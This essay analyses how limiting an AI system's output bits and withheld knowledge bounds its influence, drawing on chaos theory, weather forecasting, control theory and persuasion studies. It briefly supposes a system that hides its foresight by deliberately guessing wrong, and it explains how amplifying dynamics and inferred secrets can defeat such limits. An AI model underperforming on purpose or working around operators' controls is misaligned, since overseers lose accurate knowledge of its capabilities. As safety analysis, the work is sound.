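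dr s doubted that this was a strict law, because rules can have short descriptions. Someone who steals a rich player's account in an online game can spend the player's fortune without ever having read the game's code. The stolen password works because programmers built the game and the victim spent years collecting the fortune. As with the world-saving switch in the first section, most of the optimization happened before the last few bits arrived.

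An AI system can easily learn much of the background knowledge in training, because people have written at length about how banks, email and building sites generally work. It lacks particular facts, such as today's password or the position of one switch, and these facts can be very short.

### Does a system with poor foresight make n irrelevant?

Influence depends so heavily on foresight that n is a poor estimate of it, and one could object that n is therefore the wrong thing to count. In the password example, n is 1,000,050 both for a system that steers by a billionth of a bit and for one that steers by a million bits. A free-text assistant with a ceiling of 8,500 bits per answer may be unable to predict what most of its possible answers would lead to a year later. In that case, n would overstate its influence by a huge factor.

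As a ceiling, n survives the objection, because the proof of the 2^n inequality allows the system perfect foresight from the start.

The objection also overlooks that a lower limit reduces influence most for the systems that foresee best, which are the ones that worried people in the first place. Suppose operators cut the 20 staircase lights to three. A system that guesses the upstairs switches at random loses no steering capacity because it had none. One that guesses with 55% accuracy loses about 0.12 bits, one with 89% accuracy loses 8.5 bits, and one that always guesses right loses 17 bits.

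Operators could try to measure foresight instead and set a looser limit for a system that has little. They can use Touchette and Lloyd's theorem to show that a system has foresight, but not that it lacks it. The theorem implies that a controller that removes more entropy than any blind one could must have at least as many bits of information about the system it controls as the excess. But a system that knew all 20 upstairs switches could deliberately get only 11 right, and operators would take it for a 55% guesser. Foresight can also change suddenly when someone connects a new source of data, while the number of lights stays the same until someone installs another.

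### Withholding knowledge

Since a system can't steer without foresight, operators can also limit it by keeping it ignorant of what its outputs will do. In the mining example, after the system has set the lamps, the staff could shuffle the sites on the card that matches lamp patterns to sites. The lamps would then pick a site at random, however much the system knows about geology. The system would have zero steering capacity, and it would be no more useful to the company than a die roll.

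A more useful approach is to withhold only the information the system would need to do harm. Suppose one of the eight sites holds ore, one (possibly the same one) has a gas pocket, and the company has a separate survey for each. It gives the system only the ore survey. If the locations of ore and gas are independent, a system optimizing for an explosion can do no better than a random guess, which hits the gas with probability 1/8. With both surveys, it would hit the gas every time. But if gas tends to collect in the kind of rock that holds ore, the ore survey also gives information about where the gas is, and the company may not realise this.

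Armstrong's warning about how much an oracle could deduce from its questions applies to some kinds of secret more than others. Cleverness can't improve a guess about a fair coin tossed in another room, because thinking doesn't create information about the coin. A random password or a freshly shuffled card likewise stays secret from any system that has received nothing connected with it. Other facts about the world are connected to many other things, so the system may infer the gas, the date or the name of the engineer on duty from the wording of a request, even if operators never mention them.

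Even a random secret limits a system only until the system works it out. If the system sees the lights after one round on the 20 staircases, it can deduce the position of every upstairs switch, because it knows how it set its own. Its steering capacity then rises from 0 to 20 bits in the second round unless someone tosses the coins again. A 50-bit password lasts longer, since a million wrong guesses rule out only about a billionth of the possibilities. Operators therefore have to change short secrets after every use or keep the system from seeing the results.

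Under the inequality for observations, a system that receives a 5-bit summary of the situation can raise the probability of a disaster to at most 2^5 = 32 times what the best blind system could achieve. If the best blind system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster, the limit is 32 in a million, even if the system outputs a whole page of text.

A blind system in this sense hasn't seen the summary, but it keeps everything it learned before. Operators therefore have to ask how much harm the worst output could do if a system with all that knowledge picked it, and nobody can list everything a large language model knows. Even without that knowledge, a system can cause harm if most outputs are harmful. On the thermostat with 77 fatal settings out of 128, a system that knows nothing still has about a 60% chance of choosing a fatal one. Similarly, a command that erases a disk destroys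 the company's records whether or not the system knows what they are.

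## Whether chaos raises or lowers the limit

Foresight is especially difficult in a chaotic system, where small differences grow exponentially. The limit stays at n bits, but chaos can make the effects of a short output enormous by driving the 2^n futures further apart. It can also increase how much a system must know to choose among those futures, to the point where choosing is impossible.

### How fast small differences grow

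The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, is a chaotic system that involves no chance and is simple enough to work out by hand. It can be shown as a pointer on a circular dial marked from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are the same point. Each step doubles the pointer's reading and drops any whole number, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4.

Two pointers that start a billionth of a lap apart are two billionths apart after one step and about a thousandth of a lap apart after 20. After 30 steps the gap has grown to about a full lap, and knowing where one pointer is no longer helps predict where the other is.

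The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate of this growth. Touchette and Lloyd, whose theorem limits what a controller gains by looking, calculate it by averaging along a long trajectory:

λ = average of ln|f′(x)|

Here f′(x) is the slope of the map at x, the factor by which one step stretches a small gap there. The doubling map has a slope of 2 everywhere, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Dividing by ln 2 converts the exponent to bits, which gives exactly 1 bit per step. If λ is negative, gaps shrink and the system isn't chaotic.

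An initial error grows by a factor of about e^(λt) in t steps. The forecast horizon T is the time it takes to reach the largest error the forecaster can tolerate:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance ÷ initial error)

Suppose someone measures the pointer's position to within a billionth of a lap and wants forecasts accurate to a hundredth of a lap. The horizon is ln(10^7) ÷ 0.69, or about 23 steps. A gauge a thousand times finer extends it to 33 steps, and one a million times finer to 43. If the forecaster accepts any error smaller than a whole lap, the original gauge allows forecasts up to 30 steps ahead. After that, the pointer could be anywhere on the lap.

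### A ten-bit nudge

In binary, doubling a number moves all its digits one place to the left, and ignoring whole laps deletes the digit that crosses the point. For example, a reading of 13/16 is 0.1101, and the next three readings are 0.101, 0.01 and 0.1. After 20 steps, the first 20 digits are gone and the reading begins with what was the 21st digit.

Suppose an AI system outputs a 10-bit number j, from 0 to 1,023, and a machine adds j × 2^-30 to the pointer's starting reading. The largest possible shift is less than a millionth of a lap. But 20 doublings multiply the shift by 2^20, so at step 20 the output has moved the pointer by j/1,024 of a lap, or exactly j cells on a dial with 1,024 equal cells.

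Suppose the system's target is to have the pointer in cell 12 at step 20. If it has digits 21 to 30 of the starting reading, it can compute that the pointer would otherwise be in cell 700. It sends j = 336, and the pointer passes the top of the dial and ends in cell 12. The system can reach any of the 1,024 cells in this way, which is 10 bits of steering.

If the system knows the digits only up to the 25th, it knows which block of 32 neighbouring cells the pointer would be in. It can put that block anywhere but can't choose the cell within it, so it loses 5 bits. If it knows only the first 20 digits, and the rest are as random as coin tosses, every cell is equally likely at step 20 whatever the system sends.

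| Digits of the start that the system knows | Chance of hitting a chosen cell at step 20 | Steering capacity |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 100% | 10 bits |
| First 28 | 25% | 8 bits |
| First 25 | 3% | 5 bits |
| First 20 | 0.1% | 0 bits |

The map then deletes the digits that the output controls. By step 25 it has deleted five of them, so the system can choose among only 32 positions. By step 29 one digit is left, and the system can choose between two positions. At step 30 the nudge amounts to j whole laps, so the pointer is exactly where it would have been without any output.

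The nudge disappears completely only because its size is a round number in binary. If the machine added j × 10^-9 instead, the output would keep shifting the pointer forever. A system that knew digits 101 to 110 of the starting position could then use its output to choose roughly where the pointer is at step 100. But it chooses j only once, so it would have to accept wherever that j put the pointer at step 20.

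### Why the ceiling stays at n bits

The proof of the 2^n inequality does not depend on how the world gets from an output to an outcome, so the inequality holds whether or not the world is chaotic. A system with a 10-bit output has 1,024 possible outputs, which lead to at most 1,024 futures, however far those futures diverge.

Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, give a general reason. If a system has no outside noise, its next state is a function of its present one, and applying a function can't increase entropy:

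H(next state) ≤ H(present state)

Such a system can conserve or destroy information but can't create it. The measured entropy of a chaotic system usually rises, but Touchette and Lloyd attribute the rise to the limited precision of the measurement. Someone who can read only the first ten binary digits of the dial sees an unpredictable new digit arrive in the tenth place at every step. That digit was already in the starting position, too far down to read.

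The doubling map therefore magnifies small differences in the pointer's position. At the start, an observer would need a gauge accurate to a billionth of a lap to tell which output the system had sent. At step 20, an observer who knows where the pointer would otherwise have been needs only a dial with 1,024 marks.

This magnification matters for safety. A machine that adds a tenth of a lap at every step, instead of doubling, isn't chaotic, and the nudge is still smaller than a millionth of a lap at step 20 or at step 20 million. On the dial with 1,024 cells, the nudge changes the cell at most about one time in a thousand, and then only to the next one. If a disaster happens when the pointer is on the far side of the dial, no output can cause it on this machine, but on the doubling machine a well-informed system can cause it with certainty using the same nudge.

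A small output can therefore have a large effect, and operators can't rely on making it physically faint to prevent this. Dimming a lamp or weakening a radio signal protects people only if nothing downstream amplifies the output, or if the system can't predict the amplified result.

### Large effects that nobody chose

A system that knows only the first 20 digits still changes the pointer's position at step 20, by a quarter of a lap on average. Suppose a fire starts if the pointer is in cell 12 at that step. The probability of a fire is 1/1,024 whichever number the system sends, and also if it sends nothing. Touchette and Lloyd describe a controller that doesn't know the state of a chaotic system as one that "merely acts as a perturbation". If the fire does start, an investigator could correctly find that a different j would have prevented it. The system couldn't have known that, so it could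 neither aim for the fire nor avoid it.

A simple rule covers all four rows of the table above. Call the span of the available nudges the range, which is 2^-20 of a lap here, and call the system's error about the starting position the uncertainty. Then

steering capacity = log2(range ÷ uncertainty), up to a maximum of n bits

With an uncertainty of 2^-25, for example, this gives 5 bits. The system can steer only if its uncertainty about the starting position is smaller than its nudge. The Lyapunov exponent doesn't appear in the rule. It affects only how long the choice takes to become visible on the dial, which is less time in a faster chaotic system.

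Noise has the same effect as not knowing the starting position exactly. Suppose a draught randomly shakes the pointer by up to 2^-25 of a lap just after the machine adds the nudge. Even if the system knew every digit of the starting position, it would have only 5 bits of steering at step 20, because it couldn't predict the last five digits it needs. A shake of the same size at step 10 has far less effect, since the map doubles it only ten more times.

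If a draught shakes the pointer at every step, the shakes together have the same effect as a single shake at the start, at most twice the size of each one. Making the gauge finer eventually stops helping, because the system's uncertainty can't fall much below the size of the shaking. A very capable system could still try to measure the draughts themselves, but Touchette and Lloyd cite a result by the physicists Schack and Caves that makes this look unpromising. In some physical systems, the information an observer must gather about outside disturbances grows exponentially compared with the uncertainty it removes.

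As with the staircase lights, ignorance protects people only until the system gets better information, such as a finer gauge.

### How many steps each bit buys

Keeping the pointer in one region for several steps takes more bits than putting it there for one step. To hold the pointer between 0 and 0.5 from step 20 to step 29, the system needs all ten digits from 21 to 30 to be 0. Random outputs would achieve this one time in 1,024, but a system that knows those digits can do it every time, using 10 bits.

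Random outputs succeed for 100 steps in a row with probability 2^-100. By the 2^n inequality, a 10-bit output can raise this probability to at most 2^-90, even if the system has every digit of the starting value. This kind of control requires one bit per step, which is the Lyapunov exponent of the doubling map.

Control engineers have a general form of this result, the data-rate theorem. Its simplest case is a quantity x that changes according to

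x′ = ax + u

where x′ is the next value, a is a fixed number and u is a correction. Think of x as the lean of a broom that stands upright on a motorised cart. If a is 1.5, the lean grows by half at every step until somebody corrects it. An AI system watches the broom and sends the motor R bits per step.

Suppose the lean could be anywhere in an interval of width W. A message of R bits can tell the motor which of 2^R equal pieces of that interval the lean is in. The motor then cancels the lean at the middle of the piece. The remaining uncertainty has a width of W ÷ 2^R, and the broom's instability stretches it by |a|:

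new width = |a| × W ÷ 2^R

The uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is larger than |a|, so the system needs R > log2|a|. For the broom, log2 1.5 is about 0.585, so the motor needs more than about 0.585 bits per step. With five bits every ten steps the broom eventually falls, and with six it stays up. If |a| is less than 1, the lean dies away on its own, so the motor needs no messages.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the version for systems whose errors can grow in several directions at once. The number of bits per step must exceed the sum of the base-2 logarithms of all the growth factors above 1. A machine whose errors double in one direction and grow by half in another needs more than 1 + 0.585 = 1.585 bits per step. The paper credits Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, with more general forms of the theorem.

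Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, looked for the lowest data rate at which any method of coding and control could stabilise a system that random disturbances keep pushing off course. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that the controller needs the same number of reliable bits per step even if the broom is allowed to lean very far once in a while.

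Ten bits in total therefore keep the broom up for about 17 steps longer than it would stand by itself (10 bits ÷ 0.585 bits per step). Dividing n by the instability in bits per step gives the same kind of estimate for other systems. This limit doesn't apply to a message that sets up a machine with its own sensors, like the thermostat.

The required data rate also depends on how strict the goal is. The theorem for x′ = ax + u covers keeping x near one value, and nonlinear systems allow looser goals. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, considers keeping a chaotic system inside some region. For the class of chaotic systems he studies, the data rate must be at least the total instability minus the part that never carries the state out of the region.

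The dial gives an example of this subtraction. Suppose the system only has to keep the pointer out of the stretch from 0.75 to 1, where the first two binary digits are both 1. With each extra digit, the number of strings without two 1s in a row grows by a factor of about 1.618, while the number of all strings doubles. The chance of staying out of the stretch by luck is therefore multiplied by about 0.81 at each step, so control takes log2(2 ÷ 1.618), or about 0.31 bits per step.

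| Aim over 100 steps | Chance with random outputs | Fewest bits that could guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pointer somewhere on the dial | certain | 0 |
| Keep it out of the stretch from 0.75 to 1 | 1 in 1.7 billion | 31 |
| Keep it between 0 and 0.5 | 1 in 10^30 | 100 |

According to Kawan, the required bit rate is zero when the region already contains an attractor of the right kind, meaning a set of states that the motion settles into and stays in by itself. Operators therefore have to ask whether the disaster they fear would persist unaided. If it would, one short push at the right moment can be enough. If it takes constant correction, the AI system has to supply new bits at every step or find something else that will do the correcting.

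### Controlling chaos with small pushes

A controller can keep a chaotic system on a chosen course using pushes that are tiny compared with the system's motion. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke worked out a method for this in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many paths that repeat themselves, but these paths are unstable, so the system never stays on one for long.

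An engineer using the method records the system's behaviour, finds some of its repeating paths and picks the one that gives the best performance. She waits until the system passes close to this path, then changes an adjustable setting very slightly so that the next state falls on a line along which the system approaches the path by itself. If noise pushes the system away, she adjusts the setting again. She needs only the recordings, not the system's equations.

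Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example of chaos. They averaged the waiting time over 128 random starting points and found that it rises steeply as the permitted nudge gets smaller. Their formula implies that for this map, reducing the permitted nudge to a tenth of its size makes the average wait about 15 times longer. When they added random noise, the system spent most of its time near the chosen point and occasionally burst away from it.

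They also remarked that chaos "can be a great advantage" to a designer. A chaotic system has many possible repeating motions, and small nudges can switch it from one to another. If the system normally follows a stable cycle, small nudges can only alter that cycle slightly, just as a tiny nudge to the dial that adds a tenth of a lap stays tiny.

These pushes are small, but they take many bits. Near the chosen point of the Hénon map, an error grows by a factor of about 1.92 per step in the unstable direction. By the data-rate theorem, the controller needs at least 0.94 bits per step, or about 940 bits for 1,000 steps. A single push at the beginning could replace all the later ones only if the engineer could set it to hundreds of binary digits. A system with plenty of bits can do a great deal with very little force, so limiting the force or energy of an AI system's output is a different safeguard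 from limiting its bits.

### The logistic-map simulations

Touchette and Lloyd used the same method to test how closely a controller can approach the theoretical limit. They simulated the logistic map, x′ = r·x·(1 − x), which is chaotic for many values of r just below 4. The controller measured x and adjusted r slightly in response.

In one run, r was 3.7825 and the target was 0.7355, a value of x that the map leaves unchanged. For the first 50 steps, x jumped around the target without settling. When the controller came on at step 50, x stayed close to 0.7355. When it went off at step 150, the instability returned immediately.

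The two researchers then followed about 10,000 trajectories from different starting points within a very small region and calculated the entropy of their positions. At first the entropy rose linearly, at a rate equal to the Lyapunov exponent, and it levelled off once the trajectories had spread over nearly the whole range. When the controller came on, the trajectories closed in on the target exponentially fast and the entropy fell to a low, steady level.

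The height of that level depends on the sensor. Suppose the sensor can tell only which small interval x is in. The controller has to treat every position in that interval alike, and the next step stretches the interval by a factor of about e^λ. The controller therefore can't hold x inside a range narrower than e^λ times the measurement interval:

control interval ≥ e^λ × measurement interval

| r | Target | λ per step | λ in bits | Narrowest control interval, in measurement intervals |
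|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5950 | 0.7218 | 0.1745 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 3.6825 | 0.7284 | 0.3461 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 3.7825 | 0.7356 | 0.4088 | 0.59 | 1.51 |
| 3.9290 | 0.7455 | 0.5488 | 0.79 | 1.73 |

In the simulations, every control interval was wider than this minimum, usually by a small margin. Touchette and Lloyd suggested that this was because they had used a single exponent for each target although the controller varied r, and because they had assumed that the positions were spread evenly. Another probable reason is that the exponent is an average over the whole trajectory, while a controlled trajectory stays near the target. The slope of the map there is 2 − r, so for r = 3.7825 each step stretches a small interval by 1.78 rather than 1.51. That alone would make the intervals about 18% wider than the minimum.

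The controller did clearly worse when its sensor had random errors that followed a bell curve. It corrected in proportion to the readings without allowing for their errors. The results were as if the map had a larger Lyapunov exponent than it has. The data-rate theorem describes only the best possible controller, and a chaotic system is harder to control with a poor one.

### Steering towards a target

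A controller can also exploit chaos to reach a distant state quickly. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) introduced a method that makes one small, carefully chosen change to a setting, which the system's sensitivity then amplifies. The method still worked with a little noise and small errors in the model of the system. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, reported the first experimental confirmation in a physical system.

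Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) simplified the procedure for systems that behave roughly like a one-variable map, as the dial does. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended targeting to a mechanical system with four variables and two positive Lyapunov exponents, so small errors grow in two independent directions.

*Scale-invariance of ruggedness measures in fractal fitness landscapes* (2016) studies the version closest to a single n-bit output. The controller may nudge the system only once, at the start and by a limited amount, to bring it within a set distance of a target at a chosen later time. The target has to lie on the attractor, the set of states that the chaotic motion already visits. Given enough time, a typical chaotic trajectory comes arbitrarily close to almost every point of its attractor.

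Targeting can therefore bring the system much sooner to a state it would probably have reached anyway, but small nudges don't take it to states it would never reach on its own.

*Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) describes a system that would typically take about 10^10 units of time to come near a certain state, but reached it in about 10 units with control. Without control, the chance of arriving in any given stretch of 10 units is roughly one in a billion. If random nudges do no better than that, a controller that reliably succeeds has exerted about 30 bits of optimization, so by the 2^n inequality its choice of nudge must carry at least that many bits. A controller limited to 10 bits would succeed at most about once in a million attempts.

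NASA has used the same sensitivity to save fuel. A spacecraft near an unstable Lagrangian point, where the gravity of two large bodies and the craft's orbital motion balance, can greatly change its later course with a very small push. According to daviddarling.info, an online science encyclopedia, NASA first did this by trial and error with the ICE spacecraft (launched as ISEE-3). It later used the method of Ott and colleagues to plan the Genesis mission, which collected particles from the solar wind. After two and a half years, Genesis didn't have enough fuel to return directly to Earth, so NASA first sent it on a long detour to another Lagrangian point.

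Planning such a route means calculating a sequence of small manoeuvres. Specifying a change of speed in three directions, each to one part in a thousand, takes about 30 bits, so ten manoeuvres take about 300. Genesis needed little fuel because its navigators could send it that much information and knew the positions of the craft, the Earth and the Sun precisely. A system limited to lighting three lamps could only choose among eight routes that somebody else had planned.

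## How far ahead consequences can be foreseen in practice

Measuring the doubling dial more precisely always extends the forecast, because errors of every size double at the same rate. In the atmosphere, small errors seem to grow much faster than large ones, which may put a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however precise their instruments are.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

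The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that some fluids obey exact laws but seem to any observer to behave partly by chance. Air moves in eddies of every size, from gusts to weather systems as wide as a continent. An error about the small eddies spreads to larger ones, and errors double faster in smaller eddies.

The horizon is then a sum. Say that an error in eddies of one size takes a certain time to spoil eddies twice as wide. In the standard description of three-dimensional turbulence, each halving of the size cuts that time to about 63% of what it was. If the last stage, which spoils the largest eddies, takes five days, the stages before it take 3.1 days, 2 days, 1.25 days and so on:

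5 + 3.1 + 2 + 1.25 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

An observer who can see eddies down to a thousandth of the largest size gets a forecast of 13.4 days. Seeing all the smaller eddies too adds about three hours. The five-day figure is illustrative, but any other figure also gives a finite sum.

The sum is finite because each stage takes 63% as long as the one before. If every stage took the same five days, the sum would grow without end, as it does on the dial. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, noted that turbulence models suggest an intrinsic limit for three-dimensional turbulence but none for two-dimensional turbulence. Lorenz's critics objected that he had combined two-dimensional equations with a spread of energy typical of the three-dimensional case. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* calls this the primary objection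 to his model. The atmosphere's winds fit the two-dimensional pattern for features wider than about 400 km and the three-dimensional pattern below that, so the stages shorten only among the smaller eddies, but the sum is still finite.

The familiar figure of two weeks came from elsewhere. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report on an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. They also list later estimates:

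| Method | How far ahead forecasts keep some skill |
|---|---|
| Early global model, errors doubling every five days | about 2 weeks |
| Present forecasts with a tenth of the starting error | about 15 days in mid-latitudes |
| Detailed simulations that start almost identically | 17 days in mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Average of many forecasts | up to about 23 days |

Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, show how quickly small eddies make forecasts diverge. They ran a physics-based weather model with a 2.5 km grid five times for the same dates in June 2021, when storms were active over North America. The starting states differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in an ordinary forecast. Within 12 hours, the energy of the differences between the runs' winds had grown about 100,000-fold. After two days, the growth had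 slowed to a doubling roughly every day.

Other errors limit today's forecasts more than this early burst does. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the burst dominates only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also suggested that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest eddies. An AI system with better measurements and a better model could therefore forecast further ahead than people do now, but if Lorenz was right, the gain would be limited to days.

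### Fitting the weather after the fact

Neural networks trained on decades of past weather now rival physics-based models and forecast well up to about 15 days ahead, according to Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* They also run fast enough for experiments that used to be impractical.

Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to look for starting states that give unusually long forecasts. They took 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. For each one they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Ten days ahead, the tuned forecasts had 86% less error on average than the untuned ones, and the smallest improvement was 77%. On 61 of the dates they used more precise arithmetic, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5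 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33. They thought that large-scale weather was probably at least this predictable, and that small eddies might affect it only weakly.

But Vonich and Hakim tuned each starting state when they already knew the outcome, and they say they can't yet find such states in real time. On the dial, anyone who has seen where the pointer ended up can work out which nudge would have put it in cell 12, but that doesn't help them choose the nudge beforehand.

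Tuning the starting state can also hide faults in the model. The tuned starting states reduced GraphCast's error at day four by 62%, but they reduced the error of a different neural network, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) investigated this by leaving the starting state alone and tuning GraphCast itself, on 36 dates in 2017.

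| What they tuned | Average cut in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only, one correction per forecast | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| Model only, a new correction each day | 87% |

Correcting the model worked almost as well as correcting the starting state, so a good fit can't show which of the two was wrong. The authors now doubt their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result. They also tried keeping a change to the starting state only if it improved both networks' forecasts. These changes cut GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Those reductions better indicate how much of the gain came from knowing the starting state of the atmosphere more accurately, although the two networks may share some faults.

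### The missing butterfly

Neural networks that forecast well can still be wrong about the effects of a small change. Selz and Craig (2023) found that tiny differences in the starting state grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather, without the burst of rapid growth seen in physics-based models. Their later study covered six AI weather models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no burst. In others, the burst came from numerical noise spread evenly over the globe instead of from areas of rain, and in two of these it disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor.

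These were mostly networks that make a single forecast. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four networks that produce a range of possible forecasts, using 50 runs of each. Errors moved towards larger scales over five days, as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that neural networks fail to reproduce the explosive growth of small errors because their training data leave out the fast, small motions. They trained twelve networks of identical design on data from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying the amount of detail in the data. The network that saw every variable at every time step reproduced the error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables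 were about seven times worse than those of the network that saw only the slow variables at long intervals. The second network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without having to follow their errors.

The same trade-off appeared in the real weather. Pangu-Weather exists in versions that step forward by 24 hours, 6, 3 or 1. With 24-hour steps its forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days and small differences grew slowly. With one-hour steps the growth looked much more like a butterfly effect, and skill lasted 2 days. (The one-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, so some of the loss may come from ordinary errors piling up.)

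A neural network that correctly forecasts next Tuesday's storm may still not help a system with a short output, such as lighting a lamp or leaving it dark, foresee the effects of that output. If the forecast is the same whether the lamp is lit or dark, it gives the system no reason to choose either. And if the lamp's warmth does change the weather two weeks later, a network that doesn't reproduce how small differences grow can't show how. The accuracy of the best weather forecasts therefore overstates how well anyone could steer the weather with a faint signal.

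### Steering simulated weather

Some meteorologists hope to use the atmosphere's sensitivity to change the weather. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) credits Hoffman with suggesting that small perturbations may influence a chaotic atmosphere. Earlier attempts used large amounts of material, as when Project Stormfury seeded hurricanes with silver iodide from aircraft. Japan now has a research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

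*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes the control simulation experiment, which Miyoshi and Sun proposed in 2022 as a way to test the idea in simulation. One computer run stands in for the real weather. A controller receives only noisy measurements of that run and makes a batch of forecasts from them. If some forecasts end in an undesired state, the controller takes the difference between a bad forecast and a good one, shrinks it to a small nudge and adds it to the "real" run. Then it measures the run again.

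Miyoshi and Sun tried this on three equations that Lorenz had published in 1963, whose solutions circle one of two centres and jump between them at irregular intervals. Nudges smaller than 3% of the measurement error kept the run circling the chosen centre. This is consistent with the rule from the dial, that a system can steer only if its nudge is larger than its uncertainty, because the controller combines many noisy measurements with the equations and so locates the state far better than any single measurement could. The controller can also correct itself repeatedly, and staying near one of two centres is a much easier goal than hitting one cell in 1,024.

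The controller in such an experiment normally has the right equations, but nobody has those for the real atmosphere. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather give a rough idea of how much this matters, since most of the benefit of a finely tuned starting state disappeared when it was moved from one model to the other. Even with a perfect model, the nudges may be hard to find. The cyclone study reports that in some such experiments, small perturbations that exploit chaos "cannot be robustly found".

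The work on rainfall uses a neural network to search for interventions because physics-based models are too slow for large-scale, rapid experiments. If the network damps small differences, the search could miss nudges that would work. It could also pick a nudge that exploits a quirk of the network and has no effect on the real atmosphere.

The warmth from the mining company's lamps is far smaller than any forecaster's uncertainty about the surrounding air, and the system sets the lamps only once. The system therefore has effectively zero bits of steering capacity over next month's weather, although that weather may well depend on which lamps it lit.

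### Crowds that copy each other

People can also magnify small differences. In 2006 the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which 14,341 visitors to a website listened to songs from a set of 48 by unknown bands and could download those they liked. Some visitors had no information about what others chose. The rest entered one of eight parallel "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

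All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but they produced different hits. The best songs, as judged by the visitors who chose alone, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. One song ranked 26th of 48 among those visitors, first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers made the download counts more prominent by sorting the songs by popularity, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

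A few early clicks had a large effect on which songs became popular, but none of the early visitors knew what their clicks would lead to. Someone who controls the ranking can foresee more. In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts showed visitors the popularity ranking upside down. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the best songs eventually recovered. Choosing between the true and inverted rankings takes a single bit, and the experimenters could predict the general effect of that choice quite well without foreseeing what any particular visitor would do.

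An outsider who tried to make a particular song win by sending in one early download could have foreseen very little of the outcome. One who could put that song at the top of the list could have foreseen much more, even though choosing one of 48 songs takes only log2 48, or about 5.6 bits. The crowd copies in both cases, but the second outsider's message has a larger effect relative to the other chance events that the crowd copies.

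Nobody knows how much of the remaining unpredictability a much stronger system could remove. Some of it came from which visitors happened to arrive first and what they liked, so a forecaster who knew each visitor's tastes and order of arrival might have predicted the hits much better than the sociologists could. The experiment didn't test this. The differences between the eight worlds show how little of a song's success its quality determines, but they don't show that the rest is impossible to predict.

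### How reliably a message persuades

A message can have a very regular effect when people respond to it separately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and co-authors, 2026), a preprint from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses.

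A persuader that repeatedly beats experts must have some foresight about which words move people, but only about their average effect. If a message raises the share of people who donate from 10% to 13%, sending it to one person changes the result about 3 times in 100, and the sender can't tell beforehand whether it will. Sent to a million people who decide independently, it produces about 130,000 donors instead of 100,000, and the total will almost certainly fall between 129,000 and 131,000. If the million people can watch each other donate, the Music Lab's results apply and the total becomes much harder to predict.

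The sender may not need to know much about each reader to persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the number of facts in a message mattered most and tailoring it to the reader added little. Another study in the review found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, so the question is open. If tailoring adds little, withholding information about readers will not protect them much, because an untailored message would persuade them almost as well.

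A short output gives more protection against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI systems' advantage to the amount of information they could produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Those conversations still carried hundreds or thousands of bits. The experiments didn't test an AI that could send only 10 bits, but a system that persuades by piling up facts couldn't fit them into that few. It could still choose among 1,024 messages that people had written, and then its effect would depend mostly on how persuasive those messages were.

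*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they learn that it intends to persuade them. In that study, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims scored above the researchers' accuracy threshold, so the warning weakened a mostly accurate message. Operators can therefore reduce a system's influence without shortening its output, though only among people who notice the warning, and how much depends on how well the warning works.

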